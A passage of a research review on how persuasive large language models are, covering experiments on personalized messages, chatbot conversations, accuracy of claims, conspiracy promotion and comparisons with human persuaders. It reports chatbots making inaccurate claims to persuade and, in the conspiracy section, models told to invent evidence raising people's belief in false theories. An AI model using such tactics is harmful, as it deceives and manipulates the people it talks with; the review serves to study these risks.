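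In a published letter, Teeny and Matz argued that demographic data were too simple for fitting messages to readers and that researchers should use psychological characteristics. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answer that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain such data. They agree that richer data or a better model might produce a gain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also casts doubt on simple customization, since its experiments found no clear advantage for customized messages over a single generic one.

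### Stereotypes about the topic

A model that tailors a message to a reader's personality can say too little about what it is promoting. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) saw this in the first of three Chinese studies, which had 618 participants altogether, reported in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. They asked GPT-4 to promote smartwatches and flu vaccination to people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. For readers high in openness, it described the watch as a work of art and said little about what it does. Participants compared the two versions of each message side by side, and their personality predicted which one they preferred in only one of the four combinations of trait and topic.

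In the second study, the prompt listed features that every version had to mention, such as health monitoring and mobile payment. With this prompt, matching had a significant effect in nearly every comparison, with d between 0.32 and 0.45. The third study tested matching on other traits and on topics such as a music festival and disaster relief, and found significant effects in 16 of 18 comparisons.

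Participants also shared preferences unrelated to their own personality. Most preferred an extraverted style for the festival and an agreeable one for disaster relief. Xu and colleagues call these topic stereotypes, meaning shared expectations about how people should talk about a subject. Participants shared no preferred style for bottled water, which the researchers had chosen as a neutral topic.

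Topic stereotypes can make personalization counterproductive even when there is a matching effect. For the festival, people preferred the extraverted version by at least 0.65 standard deviations on average. The more and less extraverted halves of the sample differed by at most 0.68, so even the less extraverted half preferred the extraverted version by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. An organiser would therefore do better to send everybody the extraverted message than to send less extraverted people the introverted one.

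### AI authorship and personalization

An AI-written message may also do well because the model writes well. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tried to separate this effect from the effect of personalization in two experiments on donation appeals, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read short posts for six cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and human writers wrote the other half. Each half included one generic post, one that suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one that suited a very different reader.

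The AI posts raised more money in both experiments. In the first, an AI post received an average of 14.2% of the bonus and a human post 12.7%. In the second, the averages were 13.3% and 10.5%. The bonus was ten cents, so both differences were less than a third of a cent. Because the posts competed for the same bonus, some of the extra money may have come from the other charities, so the result doesn't show that AI appeals increase giving overall.

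Personalization had less consistent results. In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched posts, which were written for a different kind of reader, did worse. In the second, personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. These figures average the human and AI posts. The second experiment reused the AI posts, but its new human writers wrote for people like themselves, whereas the earlier writers had to write for many different groups. Caffier and colleagues think this is probably why personalization worked better the second time. If they are right, the gain is evidence about people who write for their own group, not about the model. But the gain did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the experiment can't settle this.

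Advertising studies also find that AI has an advantage without personalization. In the first study in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people each rated one of four phone advertisements. GPT-3.5 or a human had aimed each advertisement at people high in either openness or neuroticism. GPT-3.5's openness advertisement appealed more to people high in openness, whose intention to buy averaged 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. The neuroticism advertisement appealed no more to neurotic people than to others, perhaps because playing on their worries also makes them cautious. Overall, the AI and human advertisements were about equally popular.

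Their second study dropped personalization and used general techniques such as expert endorsement and limited-time offers. Of 800 people, 59.1% preferred the AI advertisement to the human one. This time the pictures differed as well as the words, and one of the researchers had picked the best of several AI versions, so the preference can't be credited to the model's writing alone.

Advertisers can also pick the best of several versions. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a test on real internet users of 50 advertisements, some of which an AI had produced by revising human-written copy. The best AI-revised version got 45.1% more engagement than the best human one. A company with a model can try many more versions than a copywriter could produce, and can benefit without knowing anything about the individual reader.

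### A personalized bot among other people's opinions

People often see an argument alongside other people's opinions. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, placing 1,265 people in small online networks around the time of the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and explained their rating. They then saw three responses and could change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants, while in the other group one came from a bot that knew whether the statement was true. The bot presented information from news articles, using a program's predictions of each person's preferred news sources and style of argument.

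People who saw the bot's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group (a table in the paper swaps the two groups' labels). They also chose to follow other participants with more accurate beliefs. But Proma and colleagues did not test a bot without personalization, and a bot with the right answer and a database of 70,000 articles might have done just as well without any information about the reader.

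Over three rounds, 70.2% of participants followed the bot at least once. They had to follow three of the six accounts on offer in each round, so someone choosing at random would have an 87.5% chance of following the bot at least once. The 70.2% figure is therefore not a sign of special trust in the bot. About 38% followed it in all three rounds, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choices, but people keeping their earlier choices could produce the same pattern.

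### Borrowed party identity

A model can also try to sound like a member of the reader's group. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, asked GPT-4 to argue using the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican. Depending on their experimental group, the 4,955 participants, about half from each party, read arguments for certain positions, arguments against them, or nothing. They then reported their views on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged, the issues the arguments covered.

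Messages GPT-4 wrote as a member of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than those it wrote as a member of the other party. The advantage was 1.71 points for arguments in favour of a position and 0.58 points for arguments against. The own-party messages were also about as persuasive as those GPT-4 wrote without any role. They were 1.23 points more persuasive when arguing in favour and 1.28 points less persuasive when arguing against, and neither difference was significant.

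The two exceptions were arguments that elections are rigged, where the voice of the reader's own party had a 4.26-point advantage over the other party's, and arguments against vaccine mandates, where the advantage was 3.69 points. Both positions are more common on the American right, but with only three issues it is hard to know whether that matters.

The researchers told GPT-4 not to use cues that would reveal its party, and readers identified the party correctly only 46% of the time. A shared identity doesn't help a speaker if the reader is unaware of it, and many of these readers may not have noticed that the speaker was supposed to be like them. The result is evidence against relying on a party's style and values alone. An account that openly claimed to belong to a fellow Republican might be more persuasive.

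### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the personalized messages are compared with. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages based on correct details about the reader beat those based on false details by 1.7 points but did 1.4 points worse than a generic message. Without the generic message, personalization would have looked helpful. Most of the comparisons by Matz and colleagues, and all of those by Simchon and colleagues, lack a generic message.

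The generic messages also differed in quality. For the generic version of their Rome advertisement, Matz and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT to write a short ad. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible, which makes for a generic message that is harder to beat. Better models may not do much to change the gap between personalized and generic messages, because they should write both kinds better.

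Ratings of a message only partly predict its effect. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of .41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. That correlation accounts for only 17% of the variation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes for this reason. Ratings could also miss a real effect. In the second donation experiment, readers rated the AI's generic and personalized posts almost identically (4.94 and 4.93 out of 7), even though personalized posts as a whole raised more money.

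The type of personal data may matter most. Age and extraversion are poor guides to whether Daniel thinks drivers are using his street to avoid the traffic lights. In the earlier example with two arguments and a divided audience, knowing which premise each listener held raised the average gain in belief from 0.165 to 0.27. If demographic data let the persuader guess the premise correctly 60% of the time, the average gain would be 0.186. That increase is a fifth of the one from knowing the premise, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale instead of 10, and most of these experiments would be unlikely to detect it.

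The evidence is still thin because most studies of persuasion by LLMs use generic messages, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). The main experiments above told the model the reader's traits or group memberships, but not the reader's reasons for holding a view, so they are a weak test of whether an AI can persuade someone by building on what that person already believes. A chatbot can ask for those reasons, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that personalization may help more in a conversation than in a single message.

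## Experiments in which a chatbot knows the listener's views

A chatbot can ask Daniel why he opposes the speed limit, and if one argument fails it can try another. Personalization should therefore be more likely to work in a conversation than in a single message. In some experiments the chatbot had only a few facts about the listener, such as age and party, while in others it also had the listener's opinion and a written explanation of it.

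### Debates against GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the 600 debates were against another participant and half were against GPT-4. In half the debates of each kind, the researchers gave the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They told GPT-4 to use these details to choose more convincing arguments, but did not tell it what the participant thought about the question.

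Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition, whatever their own view. Participants had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far the rating moved towards the opponent's side.

The odds of agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher for people who debated the informed GPT-4 than for people who debated an uninformed human (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a 0–100 scale.

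The best-known figure from the experiment is that the informed GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This is the 81.2% increase in odds expressed as a probability. Raising the odds by 81.2% multiplies them by 1.812, and odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%. The figure can easily be misread as the share of people who changed their minds or the share of debates that GPT-4 won.

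The figure describes pairs of people, one who debated the informed GPT-4 and one who debated a human. Excluding ties, in which the two opponents were equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of pairs. Ties are probably common on a five-point scale. If 40% of all pairs were ties, for instance, GPT-4 would be ahead in 39% of pairs and the human in 21%.

The 64.4% compares an informed AI with an uninformed human, so it also doesn't measure personalization. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details, and each of those groups had only 150 people. The odds of agreeing more with the opponent were 48.7% higher with the details. The original article reported this difference as significant (p = .04), but the calculation contained an error. The *Author Correction* (Salvi and colleagues, 2026) gives a p-value of .07 and an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.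 If ties are left out, the informed GPT-4 would be ahead of the uninformed one in about 60% of pairs, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The experiment is therefore compatible with no gain from personalization and with a very large one.

People given the same details about their opponents were no more persuasive than people without them (−15.7%, interval −42.2% to +23.0%), although this comparison is just as imprecise.

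The debate format makes the results harder to apply to ordinary conversations. In every group except the one facing the informed GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued for. The students who wrote essays for higher tuition fees did the same, perhaps because thinking of reasons for a position is persuasive in itself. So the informed GPT-4 may have succeeded partly by stopping people from persuading themselves. Daniel would not usually spend ten minutes arguing for an assigned side when talking to a chatbot about the speed limit, so the chatbot would not usually have to overcome this effect.

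### Customized messages and six-turn conversations

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues compared conversations with single messages. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, or in a random direction if the person was neutral. Because of a programming error, however, neutral people in the immigration experiment all received arguments for more immigration.

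One group read a generic message, and a second read one that GPT-4 had customized using details such as their religion, occupation, party and ideology. A third group argued with GPT-4 for six turns. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

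In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the generic message, the customized message and the argument were about equally persuasive, and the interview was often the weakest. The researchers had expected the interview to be the most persuasive, followed by the argument, the customized message and the generic message. The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, although the interview had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so they are good evidence against a large benefit from customization, but they could easily have missed a benefit of half a point.

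GPT-4 also had the personal details in both kinds of conversation, so comparing either kind with the generic message tests interaction and personalization together. Even the combination had no clear advantage over the generic message.

The interview's weak result is relevant to fit because the researchers told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments. It could use only beliefs and experiences the person already had that conflicted with their position. This seems to have been less effective than giving people an argument. But six short turns may be too few for such an interview, and GPT-4 may not have been very good at conducting one.

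The customized messages weren't a strong test of fit either. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise each message's main argument in one sentence, the summaries overlapped strongly across treatments. They wanted this overlap because it kept differences in argument quality from distorting the comparison. But it also means that GPT-4 mostly presented the same arguments in different ways. If fit works by choosing a premise that the listener already accepts, these messages did little to test it.

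### Three ways of using personal information

Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments large enough to detect a gain of half a point. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part in more than one of the three studies. The chatbots ran on 19 models and argued for 707 political positions. Before the conversation, participants rated the position on three 0–100 scales and explained their view in writing.

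The researchers tried three methods of personalization. The simplest was to add the person's initial rating and written explanation to the prompt. If Daniel had written that the traffic came from drivers avoiding the lights, the chatbot would have had that explanation in its prompt when it wrote its first message.

The second method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. In about half of them, the model received information about the listener, including the initial rating, the written explanation and nine other details: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the view and how important the issue was to them.

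The third method used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on conversations, about half of which included the same personal information, and let it use that information when choosing replies. In principle, it could learn that people who trust AI respond to different kinds of replies than people who distrust it.

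The table shows the estimated gain from personalization in each group of models that the researchers analysed separately. In the second and third studies, they also tested models that had all the personal information in the prompt but no special training.

| Method | Estimated gains, in points |
|---|---|
| Rating and explanation in the prompt | −0.06, 0.06, 0.62 |
| The same plus nine details in the prompt | −0.20, 0.25, 0.77 |
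| Fine-tuning on personal data | 0.02 |
| Personalized reward model | 0.35, 0.78, 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning and reward model together | 0.94 |

The largest estimated gain is 0.94 points, and the pooled gain is 0.43. The chatbots had an effect of 8.5 points without personal information, so personalization made them about 5% more persuasive. The separate estimates are much less certain than the pooled one. The interval for the largest runs from 0.06 to 1.81, so the table is not good evidence that one method is better than another.

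Other changes had larger effects. Using a reward model added 2.32 points among open models, whose weights the researchers could train. Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two were probably the same size, so the difference probably comes from OpenAI's post-training.

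Hackenburg and colleagues take the small personalization gain as support for theories that much the same messages persuade different people. This is plausible and agrees with Coppock's findings on parallel persuasion. But the gain could also be small because the model matches messages to people poorly. If Daniel and his neighbour need quite different arguments and the chatbot picks the wrong one half the time, the average gain will still be small.

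The chatbots without personal information could also learn about the listener as they talked. In seven of the eight prompts, the researchers told the chatbot to respond to the user's "specific statements and questions", whether or not it had personal information. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing a person's reasons a few turns earlier, plus any benefit from the other personal details.

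### Facts, moral values and listening

The eight prompts also allowed a test of different strategies. One told the chatbot only to be as persuasive as it could. The others asked it to:

- give facts and evidence
- argue like a professional debater
- tell stories about other people
- show that people like the user agreed
- appeal to the user's moral values
- listen first and argue later, a technique called deep canvassing
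- mix the other six strategies as it saw fit

The table compares each strategy with the plain instruction to persuade. The last two columns come from the third study, which used only commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

| Strategy | Difference in effect, all studies | Difference in effect, third study | Checkable claims per conversation, third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
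| Mixed | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Other people's agreement | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
| Plain instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

The two least persuasive strategies depend most on finding out what the listener thinks. The moral prompt told the chatbot to explore the user's values and then argue from them, and the canvassing prompt told it to draw out the user's views before offering any evidence. Both persuaded people, but by less than a chatbot with no strategy. Human canvassers have had some success with moral reframing, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI may be at a particular disadvantage here if people find it less empathic. The chatbots also had only about seven turns, so asking questions left fewer for evidence.

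Across the prompts, information density (the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation) had a correlation of .77 with persuasion (interval .09 to .99), and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and for 75% among models that had their developers' own post-training.

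However, the researchers randomly assigned prompts rather than numbers of facts, and a prompt changes other things too. Chatbots that emphasised other people's agreement made nearly eight more claims per conversation than those with the plain instruction. If each claim added 0.30 points, they would have been about 2.3 points more persuasive, but in the third study they were 0.9 points less persuasive. Facts about how many people support a policy may be weaker evidence than facts about what the policy does.

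Presenting many facts might also make personalization less useful. In the earlier example with two arguments and a divided audience, a persuader with time for only one argument gains by knowing which premise each listener accepts. A chatbot that makes 22 claims can use both arguments and let each listener respond to the one whose premise he accepts. If this happens, the listener's beliefs still determine which facts persuade him, but the chatbot does not need to know those beliefs in advance. The experiments did not test whether this happens.

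#### What remained after a month

Conversations were more persuasive than single messages at first. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 points and a further 3.6. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage. This may be because they tested only two issues and asked about immigration or schools in general, while Hackenburg and colleagues asked about the exact policy the chatbot had defended.

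One month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained. In the part of the study that included both formats, the conversation's effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0. The conversation's advantage had almost disappeared, although the intervals allow a difference of a point or two. The added effect of responding to the listener may therefore fade faster than the effect of the argument itself.

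### Persuasion and accuracy

Chatbots that gave more facts also got more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at .84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

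The prompt for facts and evidence lowered the share of accurate claims. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt and 78% with the others. For Grok-3, the figures were 45% and 73%. The reward model made open models more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points without a significant gain in persuasion. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

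To estimate how persuasive a chatbot could be under the most favourable conditions, the researchers used a statistical model to select the conversations with the most promising combinations of AI model, prompt, training and personalization. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They averaged 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

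Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary prompt for facts. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. The better evidence is that, across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of good ones and add doubtful ones.

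### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether a chatbot can answer a person's own reasons, because believers often have detailed evidence that a general rebuttal would not address. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it for three turns with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe the reduction in belief as durable and relatively large, given that most attempts to reduce such beliefs fail. They note that the experiment did not compare the chatbot with human persuaders. The control group talked with the AI about something unrelated, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from answering each person's reasons.

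The same method can spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how far the average belief moved, on a 0–100 scale, in the direction the chatbot argued.

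| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

There was no control group, but a general drift in people's answers couldn't explain movement in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Corrections also worked well on average. In the first experiment, they left people 5.8 points less convinced of the theory than at the start, although the researchers measured this immediately afterwards.

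Arguing against a theory had a larger effect than arguing for one on some measures. With safeguards removed, GPT-4o moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. Hearing the case against a theory also made people more willing to post against it, while hearing the case for it had much less effect on their willingness to post in its favour.

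Participants thought the chatbot was more collaborative and had stronger arguments when it supported the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a supportive chatbot affirmed their judgement. However, the supportive chatbot was not significantly more persuasive than the opposing one.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its false claims in support of the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect from 11.9 to 4.6 points. Part of the drop in effect came from conversations in which it ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it argued for the theory as instructed, its effect was only 64% of what it had been. The accuracy instruction made no significant difference when GPT-4o was arguing against a theory. Requiring accuracy reduced persuasion much more here than in the political experiments, probably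 because there are true arguments on both sides of most policies but few good ones for a false theory.

A chatbot can still mislead people with true statements, for example by leaving out context. A chatbot that makes more false claims is also not always more persuasive. When the researchers allowed the newer models to invent evidence, 89% of Gemini's claims for the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, but Claude raised belief more. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

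### Whether answering someone's reasons counts as fit

Suppose Daniel suspects that the council wants a lower speed limit in order to collect fines, because he believes the council keeps the money. He is 90% sure that it does. He would give his suspicion a probability of 60% if the council kept the fines and 10% if it didn't, so by the formula for linked beliefs he gives it 55%. A chatbot shows him that the fines go to central government, and his confidence that the council keeps them falls to 20%. The probability he gives his suspicion also falls to 20%. The same facts would do little to change the mind of a neighbour who has the same suspicion because he distrusts the mayor.

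The chatbot's rebuttal contradicts one of Daniel's beliefs, but it persuades him only because it relies on another belief he holds, such as that the official accounts are honest. Answering a person's reasons therefore requires knowing their beliefs, and the answer usually has to fit some of them, though not the one it disputes.

This could explain how such answers might work well even though demographic data add little. Knowing Daniel's age and party barely helps predict whether he is worried about fines or the mayor. One could object that Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots people's written reasons and still found gains of no more than 0.62 points with that method. But the other chatbots could learn those reasons during the conversation.

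A better test would stop the comparison chatbot from using what the listener says. One chatbot could answer Daniel's own reasons while the other answers those of someone else with the same opinion, with the same number of facts in both conversations. None of these experiments made that comparison. The advantage of conversations over single messages is some evidence that responding helps, but conversations also take longer and leave room for more facts. For now, the evidence that facts matter is stronger than the evidence that answering the listener's own reasons does.

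### What could hide a larger effect

The pooled estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues is precise, and its interval has an upper bound of 0.64 points. The true average gain from the kind of information they used, in the kind of conversation they studied, is therefore unlikely to be as large as several points. A larger effect would have to come from different conditions.

Researchers are most likely to find one by giving the chatbot richer personal data. A chatbot given nine details and a short explanation doesn't know whom Daniel trusts, what has changed his mind before or which of his reasons he would give up first. It could learn such things if it remembered months of conversations. Brief chats also make one hard to find, because in nine minutes a model has little time to discover what works on one person and use it again.

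Newer models might also make better use of personal information. The personalization experiments used models available by May 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 generally moved beliefs further than GPT-4o had, but Costello and colleagues didn't test them with and without personal information. A better model's generic arguments might improve just as much as its personalized ones. The most advanced models Hackenburg and colleagues tested did not clearly gain more from personalization than the others.

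Paying participants probably makes the total effect look larger than it would be outside a study. People in the UK experiments could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and most stayed longer, but they had already agreed to take part. At home, many would never start a political conversation with a chatbot. Payment could also hide one benefit of personalization. If Daniel keeps reading because the chatbot is talking about his own street, he will see arguments he would otherwise have missed. An experiment that pays everyone to read will mostly not measure that benefit.

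A minority of people could respond to personalization much more strongly than the average gain of 0.43 points. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, while age, race, religion and politics did not reliably predict who would change their minds. That finding concerns how easily people are persuaded in general. To find out who responds to personalization, researchers would need to compare informed and uninformed chatbots within each group, which takes far more participants than measuring the average.

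## Comparisons of AI and human persuaders

Personal information about the listener adds little to a chatbot's effect, but the chatbot may still be more persuasive than a person. Researchers testing this have to choose a human comparison, and they have used untrained volunteers, people paid for each success, champion debaters, professional fundraisers and campaign advertisements.

Researchers also have to decide what to hold constant. Suppose a chatbot moves Daniel's opinion by 12 points in 15 minutes, and Ruth moves it by 6 points in 5 minutes. The chatbot is more persuasive per conversation, but Ruth is more persuasive per minute. If a canvasser costs £20 per conversation and a chatbot costs a few pence, a campaign might choose the chatbot even if it were only half as persuasive.

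### Laypeople, paid persuaders and experts

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The difference was g = 0.02 in favour of AI (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), where g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point.

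This average combines very different comparisons. The human persuasion included messages by health writers, strangers' arguments in a live debate and a campaign video. About three quarters of the variation in the results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates were for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Only one study, Salvi and colleagues' debates, tested personalization, so the meta-analysis provides almost no evidence on whether personalization makes AI more persuasive.

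One reason to doubt early findings that AI persuades better than humans is that the human persuaders had little incentive to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to persuade. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with them about each question, arguing for the right answer about half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

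The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore raised accuracy more than the humans did when arguing for right answers, and lowered it about twice as much when arguing for wrong ones. But even with the bonus, the humans averaged only 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

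In a second study, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than the human persuaders overall or when arguing for right answers. It was more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers, which people chose 34.7% of the time after talking to DeepSeek and 28.2% after talking to a human. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first study. DeepSeek also had little room to outperform the humans when arguing for right answers, since people already chose those about 90% of the time.

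Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three experiments on British policy issues, people had a text conversation with a human or one of several AI models, without being told which. The researchers prompted the models to rely on facts and evidence. The table shows how far each type of persuader moved opinions on a 0–100 scale, compared with a non-political chat.

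| Persuader | Preparation | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more paid hours, with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 |
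| AI | | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had been persuasive, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, they made about 54% more factual claims, but the gain in persuasion was not statistically significant.

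The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited its speed and length. Before the limits, debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Held to a similar length and pace, the AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, which a campaign would have no reason to impose, the AI is more persuasive per conversation, but these results show no advantage over a well-prepared expert who writes the same amount at the same speed.

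The researchers also tested whether AI could raise more money than professional canvassers. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. Compared with a control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour in the study, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in pay. Comparing that cost with the donations is unfair to canvassers, who normally ask for much more than £1, but it shows how much the cost of labour could matter.

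Much of the AI's lead disappeared with time. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, among people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

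All these persuaders were strangers typing to people who had agreed to take part. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply. Ruth has known Daniel for years and can talk to him over the fence, so the results don't show that a chatbot would persuade him better than she could.

### Campaign advertisements

A political party deciding how to spend its money may care more about how AI compares with advertisements than with human debaters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a 30–60 second video of a human advocate.

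For the other issue, the minimum wage, the video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues used a result from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants. The estimated effects were 13.6 percentage points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the advertisement. The second experiment tested newer models but had no human comparison. Its effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

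People spent much more time with the chatbots than watching video. In the first experiment, the chatbots wrote about 614 words in a typical conversation, which would take two or three minutes to read alone. On immigration, the video therefore probably persuaded people more per minute. A video three times as long wouldn't be three times as persuasive, so this doesn't make video the better medium. But an advertisement can reach people who would never spend ten minutes discussing college fees with a chatbot.

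In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A fourth experiment concerned a ballot measure on psychedelics in Massachusetts. The conversations lasted three to five rounds and, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, moved voters in all three countries towards the candidate they had liked less.

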